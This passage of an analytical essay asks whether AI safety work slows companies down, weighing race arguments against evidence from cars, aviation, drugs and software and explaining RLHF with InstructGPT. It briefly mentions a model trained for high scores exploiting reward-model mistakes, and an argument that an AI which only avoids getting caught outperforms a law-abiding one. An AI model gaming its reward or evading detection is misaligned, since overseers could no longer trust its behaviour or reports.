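In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer readers who hope that careless AI companies will fail on their own. They argue that "corner-cutting is often competitive", and cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015 and Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both companies were giants of very competitive industries and still are. Yudkowsky and Soares think pressure to release high-performance products sooner and more cheaply drove the behaviour in both cases, and that the companies aren't obviously worse off for it, even after huge settlements.

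Exhaust controls, as in the Volkswagen case, are a good example of a safeguard that comes close to a pure cost, because cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people outside the car and buyers have little reason to pay for it. Both companies were giants before these scandals, so the fact that they still are shows only that they survived. To show that cutting corners helped them, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to estimate how the companies would have done if they had been honest or careful. Survival is enough to answer their question, however, because a reckless AI company that survives is still dangerous.

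They also cite a July 2025 news headline about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had won a US Department of Defense contract while, according to the headline, the most advanced version of its chatbot was still identifying as Adolf Hitler. This example comes from AI itself rather than another industry, and it suggests that at least one large customer didn't punish an obvious lapse.

*What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, came out in the week that Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud for withholding information about the 737 MAX from regulators. The group argues that as launch dates approach, shortcuts become very tempting even to executives who are neither evil nor indifferent to safety, and that shortcuts taken once can become habits. It expects AI executives to be tempted even more, because their personal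 legacies are at stake as well as profits. As evidence from AI, it quotes a researcher who wrote on resigning from OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The Boeing case supports the claim that managers cut corners, but the group only assumes that the shortcuts save time. The group also points out that the law regulates aviation safety but not AI safety. If Boeing's managers cut corners despite the law, AI companies might cut more without it, but the case also shows that the binding rules the group recommends may not be enough.

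Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, in a 2023 survey of catastrophic risks from AI, cite more industrial accidents than any of these writers. To show that competition undercuts safety, they use three cases:

- In the 1960s, Ford was losing sales to imported cars and planned to design and build a new model, the Pinto, in only 25 months. Its fuel tank could explode in rear collisions. Hendrycks and his co-authors add that Ford's president was fond of saying "Safety doesn't sell".
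- Boeing hurried to answer its rival Airbus with the 737 MAX, and its testing and pilot training were inadequate.
- In 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, which had neglected maintenance and training as profits fell.

The survey concludes that AI companies with rigorous safety procedures "will be slower and risk being out-competed". The remark by Ford's president is the clearest statement in any of these texts that safety is a pure cost, but it is a manager's opinion, and a jury later found Ford liable. Bhopal has little to do with speed, since the neglect there saved money but didn't bring any product to market sooner. All three cases are in the survey because they ended in disaster. It leaves out careless companies that had no accidents and careful companies that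 lost customers to careless ones, which would be the best evidence that cutting corners pays.

In a later chapter, Hendrycks and his co-authors cite disasters to show that catastrophes can happen even when competitive pressure is low. NASA launched the Challenger space shuttle in 1986, when its race with the Soviet Union had largely ended. The Chernobyl nuclear plant and the Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which accidentally released anthrax in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, were state projects without foreign competitors. But these cases also make it harder to blame competition for the Pinto or Bhopal, because managers evidently neglect safety for other reasons too.

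The survey also contains an argument for the tradeoff that doesn't rely on any industry. An AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the less restricted AI may do better. David Johnston makes a similar argument about safe and unsafe agents. Both arguments concern the agents that could exist, which may differ from the ones developers would actually get.

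However, Hendrycks and his co-authors don't think every safety measure reduces performance. They write that training models to satisfy users makes the models less likely to produce toxic language and improves their general abilities. They regard this as a problem because more capable systems may be more dangerous.

### Why drug makers don't race to the bottom

Other industries can also pose a problem for the race argument. If competition makes AI developers careless, it should make other companies careless too, at least where being early is valuable. Amanda Askell gave a talk on this problem at Harvard in April 2019. In the announcement, *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019), the Berkman Klein Center asked why the same dynamic doesn't occur more often in other private markets.

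Askell and colleagues use the pharmaceutical industry as their example. A drug maker gains a lot by reaching the market early, but drug makers don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that companies in established industries bear much of the cost when their products harm people. Regulators can keep a product off the market, courts can award damages, customers can go elsewhere, and the industry can enforce its own standards. Together, these pressures raise the "bottom" of the race to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept.

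This explanation holds even if safety slows companies down. Clinical trials take years, and a company that could skip them would sell its drug sooner, but no company can, so the tradeoff gives none of them an advantage. This suggests that an industry can have a tradeoff between safety and speed without a race to the bottom. The pharmaceutical industry provides no evidence on whether AI has such a tradeoff.

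In a footnote, Askell and colleagues mention two other explanations: trying to build a strong lead may not be the best strategy in a technological race, or some unidentified factor may make racing to the bottom unattractive. They admit that such factors might apply equally to AI. Either explanation would weaken the race argument without challenging the premise. They also cite researchers who worried that haste would conflict with managing the risks of nanotechnology in food. Those worries, if justified, would fit their main explanation, since the rules for a new technology are often unsettled. But the worries are weaker evidence than a record of what companies in the industry did.

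Their other industrial example is Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. They use it to explain why companies invest too little in preventing harm to people who aren't their customers. This point about incentives applies whether or not safety work is slow.

### Cars and jet engines as reasons for optimism

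Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a US Senate subcommittee that people should think of near-future AI models like cars or aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill if designed badly or misused. He recommended requiring new models to pass rigorous safety tests during development and before release. He warned that, because AI systems are hard to control even when developers prioritise safety, such standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. Ideally, though, he said, the standards would speed up safety innovation as companies raced to be the first able to deploy the next systems safely.

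Amodei's hope depends on the standards being mandatory. If no company may release a model until it passes, then a company that solves a safety problem early also releases early, so safety work helps it compete. A company that did the same work voluntarily might only fall behind. His comparison with cars and aeroplanes supports the claim that safety takes technical effort, in this case testing. He also said that the science of testing AI is much less developed than that of testing cars and aeroplanes, so he didn't think anyone could use those industries to estimate how long AI tests would take.

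Yudkowsky and Soares criticise this testimony in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They find it disingenuous to compare cars and aeroplanes with a technology that Amodei thinks has a 10–25% chance of causing a catastrophe for civilisation. That objection is fair, but they quote his hope that standards would encourage innovation and omit the warning of a slowdown that comes just before it, so readers would think he was more confident than he was that safety is compatible with speed.

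Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has gone much further. In an interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that engineers had no general principle for making jet engines safe, and spent decades refining the design until the engines were reliable enough for a twin-engine airliner to fly halfway round the world. He said that manufacturers such as General Electric have no separate group that specialises in turbojet safety, because "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". He thinks AI will likewise need no specific safety provisions, because better systems will be more useful and more controllable.

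LeCun was wrong about General Electric. According to its *2024 Sustainability Report*, GE Aerospace, which makes General Electric's jet engines, has a Flight Safety Office inside its Chief Engineer's Office, which oversees the work separately from the teams that manage the products. The company also credits a former chief engineer, Fred Herzner, with setting up a safety management team for each engine model. LeCun's broader point could hold anyway, since a company can have a safety office and still find that its safest engines are its best ones.

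A more serious difficulty is that LeCun's comparison with jet engines covers reliability better than misuse. Airlines buy the engines and also suffer when one fails, so they don't want engines that break down. But an AI model that helps someone make a weapon may be working exactly as that customer wishes, and improving it for that customer would make it more dangerous to everyone else.

LeCun and Yudkowsky both use aerospace engineering, and both think that most of the work is preventing failures. They disagree about whether engineers can learn from failures in use. Yudkowsky's example is the space probe, which nobody can repair after launch. LeCun told TIME in *Yann LeCun* that launching a superintelligence without testing would be as stupid as putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without a test flight, and that airliners became safe over decades of careful engineering.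 The magazine's editors added that thousands of passengers had died during this trial and error. In a statement reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he accepts that mistakes may hurt some people, as they did with cars and aeroplanes, but not that they could wipe out humanity.

This disagreement affects the tradeoff between safety and speed. If developers can correct mistakes after release, they can do much of the safety work while customers are already paying for the product. If one mistake could be fatal, they have to do that work first, which delays the release.

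### What would be left without the comparisons

Here are the comparisons sorted by the claim they support, and what would happen to each writer's position on the premise without them.

| Writer | Industries | What the comparison supports | Without the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2017) | Space, secure software, medicine, nuclear power | Safety takes technical effort | The premise stands, but the 50% doesn't |
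| Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It* | Volkswagen, Boeing | Cutting corners pays, though the cases show only survival | The premise rests on Yudkowsky's inside view |
| Center for AI Policy | Boeing | Managers cut corners | The premise has almost no support |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Ford, Boeing, Union Carbide | Managers cut corners | The premise rests on the argument about restricted AIs |
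| Askell and colleagues | Drug makers | Safety takes effort, which rules can make unavoidable | The premise is unaffected |
| Amodei | Cars, aeroplanes | Safety takes technical effort | The warning of a slowdown is unaffected |
| LeCun | Jet engines, airliners | Safety takes technical effort, which also improves the product | His denial of the premise loses its main support |

So the premise would lose its support in only one of these texts, the Center for AI Policy's article. That article is a short comment on the news, and apart from Boeing it offers only the departing researcher's complaint and the common-sense idea that shortcuts save time. Askell and colleagues derive the premise from opportunity cost, and Armstrong and colleagues assume it in their model without defending it. The reasons these writers give therefore mostly don't support the suspicion that race arguments borrowed the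 premise from cars and aviation, though the texts don't show whether stories like the Pinto's made it seem obvious in the first place.

Industry comparisons matter more for estimating the size of the tradeoff. Yudkowsky's 50% figure depends on them, and the opportunity-cost argument gives no figure. But none of these writers compares how quickly a careful company and a careless one released the same kind of product, so the size of the tradeoff remains a guess.

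## Whether safety was a pure cost in cars and aviation

Writers on AI races rarely check whether careful car and aircraft makers lost out to careless ones. The answer depends on whether buyers paid for safety, whether safety work delayed new products, and whether law or liability changed the outcome. Even within one car, some safety measures may be pure costs and others not.

### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

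Car makers usually cited Ford's safety campaign for its 1956 models as evidence that "safety doesn't sell." Every car had stronger door latches, a steering wheel with a recessed hub that collapsed slowly in a crash, and a mirror backed with plastic. Seat belts and a padded dashboard were optional. According to an often-repeated figure, only 2% of buyers paid $27 for the belts. Ford dropped safety from its advertising within a year. Curators at The Henry Ford write in *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* that selling safety did not increase car sales.

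Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, gives much higher figures for the belts. He quotes a November 1956 press release in which Ford said that one in seven buyers had ordered them, and cites another count of 11.2% of cars. The padding was more popular, at 45%. In their first years on sale, automatic transmission had attracted 25% of Ford's buyers, tinted glass 6% and power steering 4%.

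Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, told a congressional subcommittee in 1956 that Ford could not get enough belts. Buckle makers were used to supplying about 50 a month for aircraft, and Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day. This shortage is hard to reconcile with the 2% figure. The Ford Division had about 1.47 million customers that year, so 2% of them would have needed about 59,000 buckles at two per car, or 59 days' supply at 1,000 a day.

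The prices also suggest that people have been counting different things. A Ford catalogue at The Henry Ford, *"New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design," 1956*, lists belts at $9, while Ronan reports $25 for belts and padding and about $30 for an installed pair of belts. The 2% might therefore refer to one package. The higher figures are also open to doubt because they come from Ford, partly through Ralph Nader, a critic of the industry. Even if they are right, almost nine in ten buyers turned the belts down.

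The campaign doesn't seem to have hurt Ford's sales. Factory sales fell 26.6% across the industry and 25.5% at Ford. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%, while that of General Motors (GM) stayed at 50.8%. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, also reports little evidence that Ford lost ground to Chevrolet, GM's main brand, and suggests that most buyers weren't interested.

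These figures can't show what Ford would have sold without the campaign. Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had barely changed its own, so Ford was expecting heavy losses. Some Ford officials credited the campaign with about 200,000 more sales than expected. But Chevrolet began to pull ahead in December 1955, and in January Ford's management told its publicity staff to go back to promoting styling and performance. Nader claimed that GM executives had also pressed Ford to stop the campaign because they thought talk of crashes would put people off driving.

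If Nader was right, the pressure on Ford was the reverse of the pressure in the race argument, because GM wanted Ford to stop competing on safety. While Ford's campaign lasted, competition made cars safer. GM had refused to offer seat belts, but reversed this decision by late autumn 1955, after Ford began advertising them.

Buyers also had little chance to judge the seat belts they were offered. Many believed that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, although fires and submersions together made up about half a percent of accidents that caused injuries. In 1956 Consumers Union, which tests products for its members, bought 39 brands of belt and found that 26 failed minimum standards, including some that car makers sold as options. The manufacturers' association, which GM dominated, had opposed creating a common standard for belts.

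An earlier attempt by Nash, a smaller car maker, had gone much worse. Nash put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. Making belts standard on all its 1956 cars would have cost Ford about $37.5 million, well over its whole advertising budget of $21.8 million. Since most customers didn't want them, the belts would have been close to a pure cost.

The safety package does not seem to have delayed the new models. Ford's chief safety engineer presented his early results to the company's planners in February 1954, and the cars went on sale in September 1955 as part of the usual yearly model change.

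### What the law changed for car makers

The first federal safety standards for cars took effect in 1968. They required every carmaker to fit seat belts, so carmakers no longer risked losing price-conscious buyers to a rival that left them out.

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates the cost of its standards by having contractors take representative vehicles apart and work out how much each standard added to their price and weight. In *Cost per life saved by the federal motor vehicle safety standards*, Kahane estimated that a core group of safety technologies cost $11.35 billion in model year 2002 vehicles, or roughly $710 per vehicle. The same technologies saved an estimated 20,851 lives that year, which comes to about $544,000 per life. Most of those lives were saved in older vehicles, so the calculation compares one year's spending with the benefits of many years' spending.

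NHTSA has since published a broader estimate by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), covering 1968 to 2019. According to the trade magazine Collision Repair, the standards prevented about 860,000 deaths and 49 million nonfatal injuries. The agency valued the benefits to society at $17.3 trillion, against costs of about $1 trillion.

Car safety was a very good investment for society, but not necessarily for car makers. Many manufacturers resisted rules whose benefits were many times their costs, because most of those benefits went to people who would have bought a car anyway.

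Airbags show how buyers' attitudes changed. GM offered them as an option in the mid-1970s and sold only about 10,000 cars with them. By around 1990, Chrysler was fitting driver's airbags as standard to the cars it built in the United States, and advertising them. By then, the government required makers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, so Chrysler was partly advertising something it had to do.

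Chris Rohlfs, Ryan Sullivan and Thomas Kniesner studied what buyers paid for airbags in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life Using Air Bag Regulations as a Quasi-Experiment* (2015). Comparing cars with and without airbags is usually misleading because expensive cars got them first. Regulations forced makers to add airbags to models at particular times, which helps to separate the value of the airbag from that of the car. The study estimates that the median buyer valued airbags as if saving one life were worth roughly $10 million. Kahane's average cost per life was about a twentieth of that. The two figures cover different equipment and use dollars of different years, but the gap is large enough to suggest that well-informed buyers would have paid for much of what the law required.

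Crash tests supply some of the missing information. NHTSA began publishing comparative results in the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety started its own tests in 1995 to encourage designs that exceed federal standards. In 2012 it added a test in which only the driver's-side front corner hits a barrier. Makers strengthened their cars, but often only on that side. When the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver's-side ratings, only one did well enough to earn a good rating.

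Carmakers had evidently decided that a good rating was worth paying for. No published rating measured how well a car protected the passenger, so they could avoid paying for that protection. The institute later began to rate the passenger's side too.

### Peltzman's claim that safer cars were driven faster

The economist Sam Peltzman challenged the assumption that car safety standards saved lives. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he used data from before the standards to model how road deaths depended on factors such as income, drinking, speed and the number of young drivers. He then projected the model forward to estimate deaths without the standards. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the safety equipment, but he found that total deaths were about as high as his model predicted.

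Peltzman's figures over time suggested that car safety standards had saved some people inside cars but had led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. He attributed this to risk compensation, which he regarded as a rational response by drivers.

If he was right, safety equipment wasn't a pure cost even when it saved no lives overall, because drivers benefited from faster journeys. Safety and speed would then go together for drivers, while pedestrians bore the risk.

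Later researchers mostly found a much smaller effect. In 1977, Leon Robertson criticised how Peltzman's model was built and argued that a better one showed a reduction in deaths. *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (Robert Crandall and John Graham, 1984) found signs that drivers did compensate, but concluded that the protection from the equipment far outweighed this. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) used changes in state laws and found no significant evidence that wearing a belt made people drive more dangerously.

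These results are mostly compatible. Some drivers probably offset part of the benefit of safer cars by taking more risks, but nobody has shown convincingly that they offset all of it. NHTSA bases its estimates of lives saved largely on how well the equipment protects people in a crash, so the estimates may be somewhat too high if belts and airbags also make crashes more frequent. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) gives the agency's total for 1960 to 2012 as 613,501 lives, with 329,715 of them saved by seat belts. Federal standards can't account for the whole total, since the count begins eight years before the first standards.

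### Certification and the 737 MAX

Safety takes time in aviation. Before an airline can fly passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show regulators that the design meets detailed requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said in 2019 that this certification takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for a modified version of an existing one. Much of that time overlaps with design work and test flights that the manufacturer would do anyway, so certification delays an aircraft by less than the full period. Even so, the shorter process for modified versions gives manufacturers a strong reason to present a new aircraft as a modification of an old one.

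Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft when its European rival Airbus offered the A320neo, a version of an existing model with more efficient engines. In 2011 American Airlines agreed to buy 260 aircraft from Airbus, and Boeing decided within weeks to build the 737 MAX by putting new engines on the 737, which it had first sold in the 1960s.

Boeing mounted the larger new engines further forward and higher on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

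Airlines wanted to avoid simulator training for their 737 pilots, so Boeing designed the MAX not to require it. In a 2020 report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each aircraft sold to Southwest Airlines by $1 million if the FAA required the training. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. In both of the MAX's fatal crashes, MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor.

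Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. If Boeing had owed the Southwest discount on 5,000 aircraft, about as many as airlines had ordered before the grounding, the total would have been $5 billion, less than a third of that estimate. This comparison leaves out any sales Boeing would have lost to Airbus by requiring more training or bringing the plane to market later, and those losses might have been larger than the discount.

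Boeing's deliveries are evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that the company isn't obviously worse off for having cut corners. In 2018 Boeing delivered 806 commercial aircraft and Airbus delivered 800. In 2019 Boeing delivered 380 and Airbus 863, and Airbus stayed ahead for the next several years. The fall in 2019 was mostly due to the grounding of the 737 MAX, while the pandemic and other quality problems at Boeing contributed later on.

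Boeing's $20 billion loss is good evidence that safety is not a pure cost in aviation. It is weaker evidence against the race argument, since Boeing's managers cut corners anyway. They may have underestimated the chance of a crash, or expected to have moved on before one happened. The risk may also have looked reasonable at the time. If the chance of losing $20 billion had been 10%, the expected loss would have been $2 billion, which a manager might have accepted to avoid falling years behind Airbus.

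Boeing's legal penalties were much smaller than its commercial losses. In 2021 it settled a criminal fraud charge for about $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for its airline customers, $500 million for a fund for the families of those who died, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The families could also sue, but the largest losses came from a regulator grounding the aircraft and from airlines that had aircraft they couldn't use.

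### What crashes cost airlines

Airlines differ from Boeing because passengers can usually switch airlines and rarely know how well each one maintains its aircraft. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman, in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), measured how US airlines' share prices moved after fatal crashes. Researchers isolate the effect of a crash by estimating how the airline's shares would have moved with the market and attributing the difference to the crash. The average loss was about 1% of the company's value. Borenstein and Zimmerman noted that this was much less than the total harm a crash does.

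Before the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, a crash had little or no effect on demand for the airline's flights. Limited evidence suggests that crashes reduced demand more after 1978.

Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney's *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) compared crashes that were the airline's fault with crashes that weren't, and found a significant fall in share prices only when the airline was to blame, for example because of pilot error. Higher insurance premiums accounted for part of the fall, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed much of the rest to damage to the airline's reputation. Investors therefore seemed to expect carelessness to lose an airline customers or raise its premiums, but the losses amounted to only a few percent of the company's value.

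If an airline faces only a small market penalty after a crash, the market alone can't be relied on to make skimping on maintenance unprofitable. A small penalty doesn't prove that passengers don't care about safety, though. Regulators hold all airlines to the same rules, so passengers may learn little from one crash about whether that airline is more dangerous than the others. Insurance also spreads the cost of a crash over many years and many airlines.

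Nancy Rose studied whether airlines make such savings when money is short. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), she used data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller ones. Airlines under financial pressure may spend less on safety, or poor management could cause both low profits and accidents. Neither explanation suggests that the airlines with the worst safety records outperformed their competitors.

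### Hunt on aviation and AI

Will Hunt used aviation as a case study for AI in a 2020 report for the University of California, Berkeley. In *Research summary*, Gupta (2020) describes the report as being about how the industry adopts AI safety standards, and emphasises a measured approach that starts with uses that aren't critical to safety. For instance, an airline can use AI to predict when a part will need replacing long before anyone lets AI fly the aircraft. A company can then gain from AI without waiting for regulators to approve the most dangerous uses.

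Hunt (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, also identified differences between the two fields, including AI's faster release cycle and the difficulty of seeing how a machine-learning model works. A faster release cycle makes delays matter much more. Boeing has sold versions of the 737 for more than half a century, so it can spread a five-year certification over decades of sales. If an AI developer replaces its model every six months, a two-month review takes up a third of the model's life. The same amount of care could therefore be a modest expense for an aircraft maker but a serious handicap for an AI developer, unless the developer's rivals must go through the same review.

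### Speed and stability in software

Software is a closer comparison for AI, since AI developers are software companies. DORA, a research programme now part of Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. It measures throughput (how often a team releases changes and how quickly a change reaches users) and instability (how often releases fail or need unplanned repairs).

DORA reported by 2015 that the best software teams did well on both speed and reliability, and Harvey writes in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* that the two go together for most teams. If checking for faults slowed teams down, the fastest teams should instead have the most failures. One reason speed and reliability go together is that releasing small changes helps with both. A small change is quicker to check, and if it breaks something, the team has fewer places to look for the cause.

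DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, calls the tradeoff between speed and stability "a myth". It sorts respondents into seven kinds of team. The two best kinds, with about 40% of respondents, combined above-average speed with few failures. Another 10% were in teams that struggled with both speed and stability.

However, 15% of respondents were in teams that DORA calls "stable and methodical". These teams released changes slowly, but their products were good and their members reported little burnout. They might be slow because they are careful, or because their product doesn't need frequent changes. DORA also cites one group as a warning about speed without stability, but describes it as having low throughput as well as high instability, so it's a poor example of a fast and careless team.

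These comparisons are between different teams at one point in time. Good engineers and good tools could make a team both faster and more reliable, in which case a team that only added more checks might still slow down. The results count against the total claim, because the teams with the fewest failures were often fast. They provide little evidence about the marginal claim, because a survey can't show whether the fastest teams would be faster with slightly less testing.

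DORA's definitions also make some agreement between throughput and stability likely. In 2015 it counted the time a team takes to recover from a failed release as part of stability, but it now counts that time as part of throughput, so a team that recovers quickly scores as faster.

AI coding tools have complicated this relationship. In 2024 DORA found that teams that used more AI had lower throughput and more instability. In 2025 it found that they had higher throughput but still more instability. DORA's explanation is that teams have sped up while their means of catching mistakes haven't kept pace. In *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), DORA tells companies adopting AI to expect a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability. InfoQ (2026) reports that DORA calls the latter an "instability tax" and describes its own financial calculations as highly uncertain.

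Data from the software company CircleCI suggest how this can turn extra speed into less output. The consultancy Thoughtworks reports that teams ran 59% more automated builds and tests on average than a year earlier. But for the median team, activity on the main branch, the version of the code that goes to users, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of runs on that branch succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Both companies sell help with software delivery, so they have an interest in presenting it as a bottleneck, but CircleCI's figures come from records of 28 million runs rather than people's memories or opinions of their teams.

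Stability, as DORA defines it, is narrower than safety. A failed release usually annoys the team's own users within hours, and the team has to stop other work to fix it. A program that works as intended but exposes strangers to harm would count as stable.

### Which features decide whether safety pays

"Pure cost" describes some safety measures in cars and aviation well, and others badly. Four features of a measure explain most of the difference.

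Whether safety is a pure cost depends partly on whether buyers can see it. Car makers strengthened the side of the car that the crash test rated and often neglected the other. Ford's belts had the same problem, because buyers couldn't tell by looking at a belt whether it would hold. Giving buyers this information can therefore turn a pure cost into a selling point without changing the equipment.

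Who buys, and how often, also matters. An airline buys aircraft for decades, employs engineers who can inspect them, and loses money every day that they are grounded. Airlines' small share-price losses after crashes suggest that passengers are in a much weaker position. This may be why Boeing's share price fell much more than airlines' share prices usually do, although a 20-month grounding is also far rarer than a crash.

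Liability and regulation can also make a careless company pay, as Boeing did, or bind every company alike, as they do drug makers. Rules that bind everyone are more reliable because they don't depend on managers correctly predicting a rare disaster. But a safety standard may still raise the price of every car, and certification may delay every aircraft.

The last is whether the victims are customers. Of the 613,501 lives NHTSA counts as saved, 561,460 were saved by equipment that protects people in a crash, such as belts, airbags and stronger doors. Most of this equipment protects people inside the car, and the maker can hope to charge them for it. The maker can't charge pedestrians for a softer bonnet, and NHTSA first proposed a standard to protect their heads from bonnets in 2024, 56 years after its first car standards took effect.

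| Measure | Did buyers pay? | Did it slow the product? | What did law or liability do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts in 1956 | A minority did | No sign of it | Little, before 1968 |
| Airbags | Few in the 1970s, many later | No clear evidence | Required airbags or automatic belts |
| Extra training and a second sensor for the 737 MAX | Airlines wanted to avoid the training | Probably, somewhat | Made leaving them out very expensive |
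| Protection for pedestrians | Hardly | No clear evidence | Very little in the United States |

Aviation supports the claim that safety work takes time, but not the claim that a company gains by skipping it. The car industry offers little evidence that safety work caused delays. In both industries, safety was closest to a pure cost when it protected people who weren't customers, and even the law was slow to require that protection.

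## Experiments on preference training

Preference training means training a model on people's judgments of which of its answers are better. It began largely as safety research. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge what a model does and then train it to do what they judge well. The leading AI companies have since adopted the method, and it has become a standard example of safety work that improved the product. Users benefit from the better answers and notice them at once, much as the car safety features that sold best were those that protected buyers and made a difference they could see.

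### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story assignments.

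The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in four steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers.
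2. **Ranked answers.** For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor put several answers from the models in order, from best to worst. There were between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs.
3. **A reward model.** OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and it gave any answer a single score, the reward.
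4. **Reinforcement learning.** The first model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and an algorithm adjusted the first model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

In the third step, the difference between two answers' rewards determines the predicted chance that a contractor prefers one to the other. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that the contractor prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to raise the predicted chances of the answers that contractors chose.

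The reward model makes mistakes, and a model trained hard for high scores will end up exploiting them. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward for moving far from the model produced by the first step. The penalty is β × ln(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the model now gives a certain answer, p₀ is that probability before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength. At OpenAI's default β of 0.02, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.05 points of reward.

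Developers have since simplified the process. One popular method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation, credits such methods with making alignment more practical. Some developers also use an AI system instead of people to judge the answers. Every version trains the model to give the kind of answers the judges prefer, so depending on those preferences, it can make the model safer or better at selling things.

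### InstructGPT and GPT-3

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, they preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with a few examples of the desired behaviour, which improves its answers.

The comparison might have favoured InstructGPT, since some of the evaluators had also provided judgments that OpenAI used to train it, and the test used prompts that customers had written for it. But contractors who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly, and the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

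However, InstructGPT did worse on several standard tests. The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four of them. SQuAD consists of questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer. DROP also has questions about a passage, but they require counting or arithmetic as well. In HellaSwag, the model has to find the most likely continuation of a short description, and the fourth test is translation from French into English. All scores are out of 100, and the prompts included worked examples.

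| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

OpenAI's remedy, shown in the last column, was to keep training the model on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. This restored most of what the model had lost and hardly changed how much the contractors liked its answers. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, even at 100 times the default strength, never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

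Ouyang and colleagues describe the remaining losses as minimal, which understates them. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.2 even with the remedy, and the translation score fell from 38.9 to 34.3. InstructGPT still had what Leike calls a performance tax here. But these tests resemble only a small part of what customers used the models for. Answering questions and classifying text made up about 18% of their prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

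Training on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work) and reinforcement learning with the remedy took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Together the two stages used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining. Leike's guess of 5–20% for the whole project is higher because it also counts people's time.

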